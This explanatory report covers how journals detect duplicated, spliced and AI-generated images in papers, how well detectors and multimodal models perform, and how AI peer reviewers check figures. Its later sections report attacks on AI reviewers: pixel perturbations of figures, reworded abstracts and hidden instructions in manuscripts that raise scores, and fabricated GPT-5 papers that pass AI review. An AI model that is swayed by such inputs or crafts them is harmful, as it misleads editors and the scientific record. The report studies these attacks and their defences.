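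Chingarande describes a hypothetical case in which intruders plant 47 synthetic images at a hospital and a patient undergoes an unnecessary biopsy. Chingarande says that the real-world prevalence of such fakes is unknown, and argues that a lack of confirmed cases should not reassure anyone because detection may lag behind forgery. That is a fair reason for hospitals to prepare, but an insurer cannot use it to estimate how many of its claims contain a forged scan.

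The experiments also made deception easier in one way, because readers mostly saw isolated images. A fake used in a real claim or diagnosis may have to agree with earlier scans, blood tests, the referral and the patient's symptoms. An insurer that receives only an X-ray and a letter can't make some of these checks. Tordjman's team recommends that hospitals attach a cryptographic signature to each scan when they take it. If an X-ray has no signature, an insurer can check with the hospital that it took the image, rather than rely on someone to spot a fake.

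## How are images in scientific papers checked for manipulation?

Journal editors can usually ask only the authors whether an image is authentic, and the authors ran the experiment and prepared the figures themselves. Many journals therefore search submitted images for signs of copying and editing. This works fairly well for duplicated images, because anyone can confirm a duplicate by comparing the two copies. Images generated entirely by a model are much harder to catch, and detectors have mostly done badly on them in independent tests.

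### Blots, micrographs and acceptable edits

Most of this checking concerns western blots and micrographs, which are photographs taken through a microscope, for example of stained tissue. A western blot shows whether samples contain a particular protein, and roughly how much. Researchers separate the proteins in each sample by weight, transfer them to a membrane, and add antibodies that make the target protein visible. In the resulting photograph, each sample has its own vertical lane, and the protein appears as a dark horizontal band that is darker when there is more of it. Many blots also include a loading control, a protein such as actin whose level should be the same in every lane. Researchers use it to show that each lane received the same amount of material.

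These images are themselves the data. If a lab reports that a blood-pressure drug halves the level of a protein in rats' kidneys, the evidence is a fainter band in the lane for treated rats. Someone could fake that result by pasting a faint band into the lane, without running the experiment.

Researchers routinely crop blots and adjust the brightness of whole images, but brightening a single lane could change the finding. Joining lanes that were not neighbours on the membrane is usually acceptable if the figure marks the join. A lab may also show the same loading control in several figures if those figures all come from the same experiment.

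### What the surveys found

In the early 2000s, the *Journal of Cell Biology* was among the first journals to warn about altered figures, and it began inspecting all manuscripts for them before publication. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of how common the problem is. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, checked by eye 20,621 papers that contained the term "Western blot" and were published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. Her two co-authors reviewed every suspected duplicate, and a paper was counted as containing one only if all three agreed.

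They found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8%.

| Most serious problem in the paper | Papers | Share of the 782 |
|---|---|---|
| The same image presented as different experiments | 230 | 29.4% |
| Overlapping images, with one shifted, rotated or reversed | 356 | 45.5% |
| Copied or altered parts, such as one band appearing in two lanes | 196 | 25.1% |

Using the same image twice is the most likely of these to be an honest mistake, because an author can easily insert the wrong file. Rotating an image or copying a band takes conscious effort, although the researchers could not establish anyone's intent.

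The rate was below 2% until 2002, jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and then stayed near or above 4%. Among journals, it ranged from 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. Early inspection may explain the low rate, but journals also differ in how many images their papers contain.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) lists rates of 6.1% for *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, 16% for *Toxicology Reports*, 19% for animal studies of depression and over 25% for a sample from the journal *Bioengineered*. In its own review of 608 animal studies on a type of bleeding around the brain, 243 (40%) had problems, nearly all of them with images.

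These figures don't show a tenfold increase since 2016. Aquarius and colleagues investigated this field because hundreds of treatments had apparently worked in animals and none in patients. They also used software that compares papers with each other, which helped them find 133 papers that shared an image with another paper. Bik's survey could not detect this problem.

Reported duplication rates also depend on what counts as duplication. An earlier study by Oksvold reported duplication in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals, while Bik and colleagues found it in 6.8% of 427 papers from the same journals. Many of Oksvold's cases showed the same experiment twice, which Bik's team did not count as a problem.

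### How software finds a duplicate

Christlein (2010) showed that many methods for finding copied regions are variants of one common procedure, and Christlein, Riess and colleagues (2012) compared such methods at different image sizes and levels of compression. A typical version works like this:

1. **Extract local features.** The program picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a band or a dark spot in tissue, and describes the pixels around each one with a list of numbers. The list changes little if someone rotates or resizes the image.
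2. **Match them.** The program pairs points with similar lists, within one image, between images in the same paper, or between the paper and a database.
3. **Keep the matches that fit together.** Many pairs are accidental, because bands look alike. If one region is a copy of another, a single rotation, flip or change of size should explain most of the pairs.
4. **Refer the region to a person.** The program highlights both areas so that someone can compare them.

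In the third step, the program looks for values that move every point (x, y) to the position of its match (x′, y′):

x′ = s(x cos θ − y sin θ) + a

y′ = s(x sin θ + y cos θ) + b

Here s is the scale factor, θ is the angle of rotation, and a and b are the horizontal and vertical shifts. To test for a mirror image, the program first replaces x with −x.

Suppose a point at (40, 20) matches one at (260, 70), and a point at (90, 20) matches one at (210, 70). Both pairs fit a mirror image with a = 300 and b = 50, but they also fit a half-turn with a = 300 and b = 90. A third point at (60, 80) can distinguish the two, because the mirror image would put its match at (240, 130) and the half-turn would put it at (240, 10). Once the program has chosen a transformation, it discards any pair whose second point is far from the predicted position.

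Accidental pairs rarely fit the same shift. If they fell at random in a panel of 300 by 200 pixels, the probability that one landed within 3 pixels of the predicted spot would be π × 3² ÷ 60,000, or about 1 in 2,100. Ten agreeing pairs would therefore be strong evidence of copying. Blots are an exception because their bands sit in rows at regular intervals, so several accidental pairs can fit the same shift, which is one reason a person has to check the matches.

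The result can also depend on which copy of the image the program receives. *Towards a Systematic Screening Tool for Quality Assurance and Semiautomatic Fraud Detection*, from 2016, tested an algorithm on two images from a paper that the journal later retracted. The algorithm easily aligned the cropped versions on a whistleblower's blog, but gave a different result for the versions in the paper. Aquarius and colleagues mention similar behaviour in Imagetwin, a commercial screening tool. It may find a duplicate when scanning a single high-resolution figure but miss it when scanning the whole PDF, or the other way round. A scan without flags is therefore weak evidence that a paper has no duplicates.

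### Splices, patches and noise

If someone pastes in a band from an unpublished blot, there may be no second copy to find, but the join can still leave traces, such as an abrupt change in the background between two lanes. This change may be too faint to notice at first. For example, background values of 250 and 253 on a scale of 0 to 255 both look white. If an examiner stretches the range from 245 to 255 across the whole scale, these values become about 128 and 204, and a straight edge appears between mid-grey and light grey. Bik used the colour adjustment in an ordinary image viewer for this kind of inspection.

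Noise, the fine random variation that cameras and scanners add to an image, can also reveal manipulation. A program can subtract a blurred copy of the image from the original, which leaves mostly noise, and then measure how strong the noise is in each small area. A patch of plain grey that hides a band has too little noise, and a region from another photograph may have more or less than its surroundings.

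Compression weakens the noise check. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Suppose the step for one fine pattern is 20, and its strength is 3 in the original background and 7 in a pasted region. Both values round to zero, so the difference disappears. Coarse shapes such as bands survive much better, so duplicate search usually tolerates compression that ruins a noise check. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026), Bik points out that published images have often lost the fine detail the camera recorded.

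Even a clear splice does not prove fraud, because the authors may have cut out irrelevant lanes and forgotten to mark the join. Bik's survey did not count such cuts, or patches on empty background, although some journals would reject them.

### Screening at journals

The *Science* journals use a commercial tool called Proofig, and the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) uses Imagetwin. Both compare the images in a manuscript with each other and with millions of published images. Imagetwin's database held about 75 million when Aquarius's team used it. Publishers also run some checks jointly through the STM Integrity Hub, a service of their trade association. One such check looks for manuscripts submitted to several journals at once.

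Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) describe ASM's year-long trial of Imagetwin in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*. Whenever Imagetwin flagged an image, a specialist inspected it by eye, then laid one copy over the other in Photoshop and subtracted them. Identical pixels give zero, so a true duplicate turns black. Only concerns that passed all three stages went to the ethics team.

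Of 2,627 accepted manuscripts that ASM screened, 410 had a problem with a figure: 248 had duplications, 125 had unmarked splices, and 37 had adjustments to only part of an image. The duplication rate was 9.4% among the manuscripts screened with Imagetwin. ASM reports a rate of 3.9% because it counts all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including those without suitable images, and concludes that the rate has not risen since Bik's survey. The 9.4% rate is fairer to compare with Bik's 3.8%, since Bik also chose papers likely to contain suitable images. The difference may still reflect better detection rather than worse conduct.

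Neither ASM nor Aquarius's team measured Imagetwin's sensitivity or specificity. Aquarius and colleagues found some duplicates by eye that the software had missed. They also cleared seven of 250 suspicious papers after closer study or contact with authors and editors. People had already examined the software's flags by then, so this figure is not the software's false-alarm rate. Proofig tells customers in *Image Duplication Detection* that its flags are for human review and are not verdicts.

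During ASM's trial, Imagetwin could not check graphs or line drawings, so it would not have checked the chart from the hypothetical blood-pressure trial, whether the chart was genuine or invented.

### Generated images have no original to match

Duplicate search works because people who fake images by hand tend to reuse material. In *Data Integrity in Scientific Research* (Oh), an interview article by a marketing manager at the blotting-equipment company Bio-Rad, Bik recalls the "tadpole" paper mill, a seller of ready-made manuscripts that apparently pasted tadpole-shaped bands onto identical backgrounds. By 2020, investigators had used the repetition to identify more than 400 of its papers. An image model can draw new bands and a new background for every paper, leaving no earlier copy for the software to find.

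Some screening services also try to detect generated images directly. In *GAN-Blot*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent a small set of blots they had generated to the paid services of Imagetwin and Proofig, and neither service flagged any as AI-generated. The set was too small to give an error rate, but Bik also finds both tools unreliable for this purpose. They sometimes miss generated images and flag low-contrast images from older papers, which are probably genuine.

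An editor might try a free detector instead. In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) tested three such detectors on 48 blots generated with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in May 2024 and 48 genuine blots from papers published in 2015. An image counted as flagged if the detector gave it more than a 50% probability of being AI-generated.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
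| Is It AI? | 95.8% | 54.2% |
| Illuminarty | 70.8% | 41.7% |
| Hive Moderation | 18.8% | 87.5% |

Is It AI? looks impressive if a user sees only its sensitivity. But suppose a journal runs it on 1,000 blots, of which 5% are fake. It would flag 48 of the 50 fakes and about 435 of the 950 genuine blots. In general, if p is the share of images that are fake, then

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

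With these numbers, the share of flagged images that were actually manipulated would be 0.0479 ÷ (0.0479 + 0.4351), or about 10%. The specificity estimate comes from only 48 images, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 67%, but across that range only about 8% to 13% of flags would be correct.

A pass would be more informative than a flag. Only about 2 of the 517 unflagged images would be fake, although this holds only for fakes like those in the test.

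Nobody knows what share of blots in submitted papers are generated. If it were 0.5%, 1% of the flags would be correct. Gosselin suggests using detectors only on papers that already look suspicious, which raises the share of generated images among those tested. If half the images were generated, two thirds of the flags would be correct. If 5% were generated, a detector with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.4% for nine in ten flags to be correct.

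Cropping also affects the results. When Gosselin cut the same blots from four lanes to two, the sensitivity of Is It AI? fell to 58.3% and its specificity rose to 91.7%. In both versions, a random fake had about a 90% chance of getting a higher score than a random genuine blot. Cropping had mainly lowered the scores of fake and genuine blots alike, so fewer of either kind scored above the 50% cut-off.

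### Newer fakes and newer tests

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, used ChatGPT Images 2.0, a newer model than DALL-E 3, to alter 52 genuine pictures of blots and tumours so that they appeared to show a different result. They showed the altered pictures, mixed with the originals, to 24 researchers who have PhDs and review manuscripts. The researchers could not tell the two apart, calling 38.5% of the altered images fake and the same share of the genuine ones.

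Luo's team also retested two of Gosselin's detectors. The detector Is It AI? ranked a random fake above a random genuine image 73% of the time, down from 90%, and Illuminarty stayed at chance. A third detector, AI or Not, did best, at 79%. The two studies used different kinds of images, and the detectors may have changed in between, so the newer image model may not be the only reason for the decline. Luo's team also discarded unsuccessful forgeries, which made the test harder than if they had kept every attempt.

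Other microscopy images may be equally hard to judge. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* describes a blind survey of 250 scientists in which experts correctly identified 40 to 51% of real and generated images.

Two detectors built specifically for blots performed poorly when Shao and colleagues tested them on their generated blots. One had separated real from fake on its own test set, but gave the new fakes scores close to those of real images. The other can run in 120 configurations. Their median accuracy was 49.5% when real and fake images counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing, and only four configurations exceeded 60%.

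Six general-purpose detectors did no better. Shao's team tested them on 360 of its most plausible fakes, and each caught less than 20%. Effort, the detector that caught the most, flagged 19% of these fakes but 29% of genuine blots from published papers, so a flag from it made a blot slightly more likely to be genuine. These results come from the people who built the generator, but they have released the images for others to test.

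Three specialists, including two molecular biologists, failed to identify 81% of a sample of these blots as synthetic, though they considered only 56% of them fully realistic. The specialists evidently did not call a blot fake just because something about it looked odd. That caution is reasonable, since genuine blots often have faint bands, blurred edges and unusually smooth backgrounds.

Training a detector on generated scientific figures helps it catch fakes, as long as they come from an image model it was trained on. For *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected about 73,000 real figures and 151,000 generated ones, including diagrams and experimental figures. None of nine existing detectors caught more than 15.3% of the generated figures. After the researchers trained the detector Effort on fakes from two image models, one by Google and one by OpenAI, its average accuracy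 on real figures and both kinds of fake reached 95.6%. When they trained it only on fakes from Google's model, it caught 98% of those but only 28% of the fakes from OpenAI's.

Saving the figures as JPEG files cut the fully trained detector's accuracy from 95.6% to about 71%. The loss was almost the same at the mildest compression setting tested as at the strongest. The detector therefore seems to depend on traces that disappear when a figure is saved as a JPEG, which someone could do without intending to deceive.

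More training data may help detect other kinds of manipulation. *Rescind* (2026) introduces a specialised detector and a collection of 600,000 forged biomedical images covering four types of manipulation, including duplication and splicing.

### Can a multimodal model do the job?

An editor could also ask a general multimodal model. *AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of these models on whether academic images were untouched, partly edited by AI or wholly generated. GPT-4.1 was right 66.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 64.4%. The newer GPT-5.1 scored 51.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 25.4%, while people scored 44.2%. Models could also answer "not sure", so some low scores may partly reflect those answers rather than wrong ones.

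In the study, the most accurate specialist detector on a simpler choice between real and fake was AIDE, at 79.5%. But AIDE scored only 44.7% on a measure that gives real and fake images equal weight. Together, the two figures imply that it gave almost every image the same label. A detector called DDA is a better choice, with 74.2% accuracy and 67.1% on the equal-weight measure.

*THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested 16 models on older forms of manipulation. GPT-5 correctly classified 73% of images in which part of the picture had been copied elsewhere, but only 44% of spliced images. For duplicated panels, models had to name every edit that made the two copies differ, such as a rotation or a flip. GPT-5's score fell from 38% with one edit to 17% with three. A feature-matching program has less trouble with such combinations because it calculates the rotation, flip and change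 of size together.

Ma's team also included 152 problems from 41 retracted papers. On the real duplications, GPT-5 scored 23% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 50%. Both benchmarks used models from 2025 or earlier and showed them the images directly. A newer model might do much better by running a matching program. For now, dedicated software and a trained person are the safer choice for finding duplicates.

### What happens after a flag

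At ASM, the ethics team first asks the authors for an explanation and, if necessary, the original files. Most problems in the trial turned out to be mistakes. Authors had left placeholder images in a figure, mislabelled folders or reused a control image without saying so. They could usually replace the image or explain the reuse in the caption.

Twelve of the 410 cases went to the journals' editors. In three, the authors had to repeat the experiment, and in three others they could use data from a replicate they had already run. In the remaining six, ASM withdrew its acceptance because the authors had no satisfactory explanation or could not supply the original data. The average duplication case took 14 emails, and complicated ones took up to 42. ASM estimates that resolving a problem takes about 1.5 hours of staff time before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards. It now screens manuscripts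 at the revision stage, before accepting them.

After a paper is published, the journal can correct it, attach an expression of concern (a public warning that the findings may be unreliable) or retract it. Aquarius and colleagues reported the problems they found to journals or publishers. By July 2025, 55 of the 243 papers had a correction, 7 had an expression of concern, 5 had a notice that an investigation was under way, and 19 had been retracted. Nearly two thirds had no recorded action. Nine of the 55 corrected papers still contained problems, some of which the researchers noticed only after the correction.

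Slow action leaves unreliable results in circulation, but a mistaken accusation can seriously harm an honest researcher. In the 1,000-blot example, a journal that treated every flag as evidence of fraud would wrongly suspect researchers over 435 genuine images. Even confirming that an image was manipulated does not establish who was responsible. Marc Tessier-Lavigne stepped down as president of Stanford University in 2023 after an investigation into image manipulation in papers he had co-authored. According to an editor's note on Oh's article, the investigation found that Tessier-Lavigne had not personally engaged in misconduct and had not known about any manipulation.

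Bik's survey counted a paper only if all three researchers considered the evidence unequivocal, and they failed to agree on about one in ten of the papers Bik had first selected. It is rarely possible to show to that standard that an image is AI-generated from its pixels alone. Bik told Times Higher Education that proving this "is really hard". In the same article, the computer scientist Jinjin Gu says that a detector's result can justify a closer look but should not be the only basis for an accusation.

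When an image has been duplicated, an editor can show the authors both copies and ask them to explain. A high score from an AI detector doesn't identify anything specific for the authors to explain, so the editor should ask for the original files without accusing them of anything. If the authors can't produce the files, the journal can reject the paper for missing evidence without having to prove how the image was made.

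## How well do AI reviewers judge the figures in a paper?

Part of an AI reviewer's job is to decide whether a paper's figures agree with its text and support its claims, which is a broader task than finding reused images. AI reviews find real errors, including some that human reviewers missed, but there is much less evidence that they check figures well. In the most direct tests of figure checking, models missed many errors, and perturbing pixels in the figures raised the scores that several open models gave a paper.

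### Where conferences use AI reviews

AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of a large AI conference, gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. It receives each paper, including the figures, as a PDF with all images converted to the same resolution, plus a text version that preserves tables and equations. An OpenAI model then examines the paper in several stages and can run code in some of them. One stage checks every figure and table in the results, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025).

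AAAI's AI review gave no score or recommendation. It was clearly labelled and appeared beside at least two human reviews, and people made all the decisions. AAAI also planned to have AI summarise the reviewers' discussions for senior committee members.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, is running an experiment in 2026 in which some reviewers can consult a language model while writing their own reviews. Its description of the experiment does not specify whether the model receives the figures. Authors can also get feedback from a Google tool, but NeurIPS does not share that feedback with reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* mentions a similar plan to give AI feedback to authors at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language technology.

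### What AI reviews do well

The AAAI system produced all its reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. Human reviewing on that scale is hard to organise. AAAI-26 needed more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Authors' ratings of thoroughness also varied less for the AI reviews than for the human reviews.

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67) for identifying technical errors. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a person would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary and respondents knew which reviews came from AI, so it measures opinion rather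 than accuracy. The complaints included misread tables and equations.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) quotes authors who say the tool found an invalid proof and a critical bug. Such cases show that AI can catch serious errors before publication, but they come from the tool's own evaluation and concern mathematics and algorithms rather than figures.

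Biswas and colleagues inserted 783 errors into copies of published papers, one at a time. The AAAI system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a model given a single prompt. But the researchers edited the papers' source text, which can change a caption or a table but usually not the picture inside an image file. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the system reads figures.

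### Finding errors that authors have confirmed

Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, therefore built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Most of the errors led to a correction, and 32 led to a retraction. They include 37 faulty equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated figures, and 18 mismatches between values in the text, tables and figures.

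Each model received the full text and images and had to list every error with its location. A second model then checked whether each reported error matched a confirmed one. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of a model's reports that matched a confirmed error. The table's last two columns show the share of errors a model found at least once in four attempts.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Equations and proofs, four attempts | Duplicated figures, four attempts |
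|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.1% | 21.1% | 62.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1% | 10.1% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 3.0% | 6.0% | under 5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 6.0% | under 5% | 44.4% |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall recall and was good at mathematics, but it found none of the duplicated figures. A conference that chose its reviewer by overall recall would have picked a model that missed this kind of image problem.

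Giving a model the images did not always help it find errors that did not depend on a figure. On 48 such errors, o3's recall was higher with the images (34.6%) than without them (25.7%), but GPT-4.1's was lower with them (0.5%) than without (8.4%).

About 15 of every 16 errors that o3 reported did not match a confirmed error. Some of those reports could have been right, because SPOT counts any unlisted error as a false alarm. If a paper has three real errors and the benchmark lists one, a model that finds all three gets a precision of 33%. Based on expert reviews of some of the models' answers, Son and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much.

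Precision looks much better when authors judge each point themselves. *PaperDoctor* (2026) tested a newer review tool by having authors judge 1,299 issues that the tool had raised in 30 unpublished papers. They accepted 67% of the issues marked as errors and 71% of those marked only as warnings, so the severity labels were a poor guide to which issues were real. Many of these issues were probably smaller than the ones in SPOT, and the test can't show how many errors the tool missed.

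The models tested in SPOT date from early 2025. Later models are far stronger at mathematics and code, so the low scores may no longer apply. However, strength in mathematics did not carry over to figures in this test.

### When a figure contradicts its table

Suppose the paper on the blood-pressure drug reports its main result twice. In a table, the drug lowered blood pressure by 6 points more than the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 12.9. The interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't rule out that the drug has no effect. Five pages later, a figure shows the same difference with an error bar from 2.5 to 9.5, labeled in the caption as a 95% confidence interval. A reader who sees only the figure will conclude that the drug works.

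To catch this, a reviewer has to notice that the table and figure report the same quantity, and then compare the widths:

- Table: (12.9 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 6.9 on each side of the average
- Figure: (9.5 − 2.5) ÷ 2 = 3.5 on each side

The ratio is 6.9 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.97. A 95% interval normally extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the figure probably shows one standard error and has the wrong caption. The authors' data would confirm whether this is right. A model that received only the paper's text would miss the problem, because the caption and the table seem to agree.

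Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMM-Bench*, tested models on real inconsistencies in papers. They searched 18,009 public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and confirmed 384 inconsistencies in 353 papers. The most common were contradictions within a single figure (23.7%) and between a figure and the text (21.9%). The models answered multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about what the inconsistency was, how to fix it, or which item conflicted with a given figure or table.

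The best of 21 models, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, averaged 53.9%, while guessing would give 25%. Accuracy fell as models had to search more of the paper. When asked what the inconsistency was, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65.9% correctly with only the relevant excerpts, 54.7% with the whole page and 39.8% with the whole paper. But the researchers shrank each whole paper into five collages of pages, so some of that drop may come from lost detail.

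Many models could guess the answer from the wording of the options. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.6% without seeing any of the paper. Selch and colleagues rewrote the options in a uniform, structured format, which cut this to 34.0%. They also measured how much the paper's content contributed:

reliance on the paper = (score with it − score without it) ÷ (100% − score without it)

Eight researchers each answered ten questions in the original wording. They scored 77.5% with the relevant excerpts and 27.5% without them, so the excerpts closed 69% of the gap to a perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on the same set of questions with the excerpts, at 81.6%, but it also scored 70.1% without them, so the excerpts closed only 38% of its gap. The human sample is small, but the comparison shows how a model can outscore people on a test about figures while relying less on the figures.

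PRISMM-Bench has no precision or recall scores because every question contains an inconsistency that a reviewer had already found. It therefore never tests whether a model can tell that something is wrong, which is the hardest part of the job. It also doesn't measure how often a model would report a contradiction in a sound paper.

### Papers without any experiments

Consistency checks also can't catch a chart drawn from an invented table, because the chart and table will agree. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, with made-up data and matching charts. Three OpenAI models then reviewed the papers. The researchers had first run these reviewers on 200 real ICLR submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter threshold, an average score of 7, came closest to the conference's real acceptance rate of 31.7%.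 At the looser one, 6.67, people had an estimated 50% chance of accepting a real paper.

| How the fake paper tried to persuade | Accepted, stricter | Accepted, laxer | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A flawed proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
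| Favourable comparisons only | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 82%, but the 67% is easier to interpret because it can be compared directly with the conference's acceptance rate. The two thresholds are also very close. If three reviewers give whole-number scores, one extra point from one reviewer raises the average from 6.67 to 7.

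The AI reviewers sometimes gave acceptable scores to papers whose integrity they had questioned. When o3 raised an integrity concern about a paper that used all five methods, it gave an acceptable score 29.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues then required the reviewers to check for fabrication in a set of 50 real and 50 fake papers. The share of papers that drew a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted under the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. When used as a detector, o3 caught 81.6% of the fake papers and wrongly flagged 44.9% of the real ones.

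The study did not give the fake papers to human reviewers, who also usually trust that an experiment happened. Its AI reviewers read each paper once, without the code and literature search that the AAAI system has. The study also did not test the charts separately from the text, so nobody can tell how much the invented figures contributed to the results.

An AI reviewer's score can rise even when every figure stays the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, rewrote only the abstracts of 80 rejected papers, about 3.5% of the text. The best of three rewriting styles significantly raised the AI scores of about 38% of the papers.

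### Changing only the pixels of a figure

Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, tested whether altering the figures alone can do the same. Their benchmark, PaperGuard, has 1,136 papers from ICLR and F1000Research, a publisher with many biomedical papers, though the pixel tests used a random sample of 120. The AI reviewer scores eight aspects of each paper from 1 to 10, including soundness, originality and clarity, and the researchers add up the changes. Suppose a paper gets 5 for every aspect, or 40 in total. A rise of 12 points would take it to 52, an average of 6.5. (The study gives 80 points as the largest possible change, but scores from 1 to 10 allow at most 8 × 9 = 72.)

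Pixel perturbations made with full access to three small open models raised the total by 9.2 to 14.1 points on average. The next table shows the average rise for two of the three attack methods. One limits how much each pixel value can change, and the other searches for the smallest overall change that works.

| Test | Limit on each value | Smallest overall change |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, models with 7 billion parameters | 11.1–12.8 | 9.2–9.9 |
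| Figures made for one of these models, shown to another | 9.8–12.5 | 6.3–8.1 |
| Figures made for a small model, shown to models with 24–32 billion | 7.4–8.9 | 5.0–6.1 |
| Full access, then resizing and JPEG compression | 8.9 | 7.0 |

The transfer results show that an author could raise a score without access to the reviewing model, at least between open models.

Zhao and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that attackers can reliably manipulate other state-of-the-art reviewers. They did not test altered figures on any commercial model or on a complete system like AAAI's. They cropped the important figures by hand and gave them directly to the model, leaving the full conversion of a PDF to future work. AAAI's system also reviews in stages, criticises its own draft and gives no score that an attacker could inflate. AAAI mentions safeguards against attacks hidden in manuscripts,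 but its FAQ gives no results for pixel changes.

The model may have read every value in the figure correctly and still written a more favorable review, so a higher total does not show that it misread the figure, either. A paired test that asks for specific values could show whether it did.

Zhao and colleagues also found that instructions hidden in a paper can raise the scores given by both open and commercial models.

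### Detecting an altered figure

The researchers tested three ways to flag altered figures before review. In the simplest, a model judges whether the paper contains an attack. The second condenses the whole paper into one set of numbers and classifies those numbers. The third, the team's own method, examines each figure separately and searches a library of known attack patterns for a close match. In the full version, another model then checks whether the match is a real attack.

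| Defence | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked to judge | 35.6% | 90.0% | 1.00 |
| Classifier for the whole paper | 72.5% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Search for known patterns | 93.5% | 90.3% | 0.10 |

The model used as a judge flagged every clean paper, so its 90% sensitivity doesn't show that it can tell flawed papers from clean ones. The classifier detected none of the flawed papers but was still 72.5% accurate because it passed most of the clean ones.

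The pattern search's false-alarm rate of 0.10 could mean 10% or 0.1%. For the judge, 1.00 means 100%, which suggests 10%. But a 10% false-alarm rate means a specificity of 90%, and with a sensitivity of 90.3%, accuracy could not reach 93.5%, because it always lies between the two. A rate of 0.1% would fit if two thirds of the test cases were attacks, as in the study's general design.

If 1% of the papers at a conference had altered figures, about 90% of the search's flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but only 8% at a rate of 10%.

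It is also uncertain how well the search would catch new kinds of altered figure. The design called for some unseen patterns, but the results for figures don't distinguish them from the known ones. Separate tests of new patterns cover only text, where the search caught all 200 papers with reworded attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. GPT-4o, asked to judge the same papers, caught 95% of those with attacks and flagged no clean ones, so a judging model does not always flag everything.

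The result for text may not carry over to figures. A search can recognise a reworded instruction because its meaning stays the same, but a pixel perturbation has no meaning to match. An attacker computes a new perturbation for each figure and could choose one that looks unlike anything in the library. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that fixed tests can overstate how reliable AI reviewers are once authors adapt to them. A harder test of the search would let an attacker see which figures it flags, alter them again and resubmit.

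## Which methods help models read misleading charts correctly?

A misleading chart usually still contains the right answer, so a model may be able to recover it from the image alone. Most methods researchers have tested make the model write down what the chart contains before it answers. The best of them nearly double the accuracy of small models on misleading charts, but they also introduce new errors, including on charts that aren't misleading.

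### Six corrections compared

Tonglet and colleagues tried six corrections on three small open models, Qwen2VL-7B, Ovis1.6-9B and InternVL2.5-8B. Four keep the chart and expand the prompt with the axis labels, the data table, both, or a warning that describes the chart's flaw. The model itself has to extract the labels and table from the image.

The other two methods replace the original chart. In table-based answering, a text-only model (Qwen2.5-7B) answers the question using only the extracted table. In redrawing, the same text-only model turns the table into plotting code, and the chart-reading model answers from the new chart. If the code doesn't run, the chart-reading model uses the original chart.

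| Correction | Misleading charts, average accuracy | Honest charts, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 54.1% |
| Warning about the flaw | 25.7% | 54.6% |
| Axis labels added | 24.5% | 52.2% |
| Table added | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Table and axis labels added | 25.7% | 50.5% |
| Table-based answering | 42.0% | 47.0% |
| Redrawn chart | 32.4% | 50.5% |

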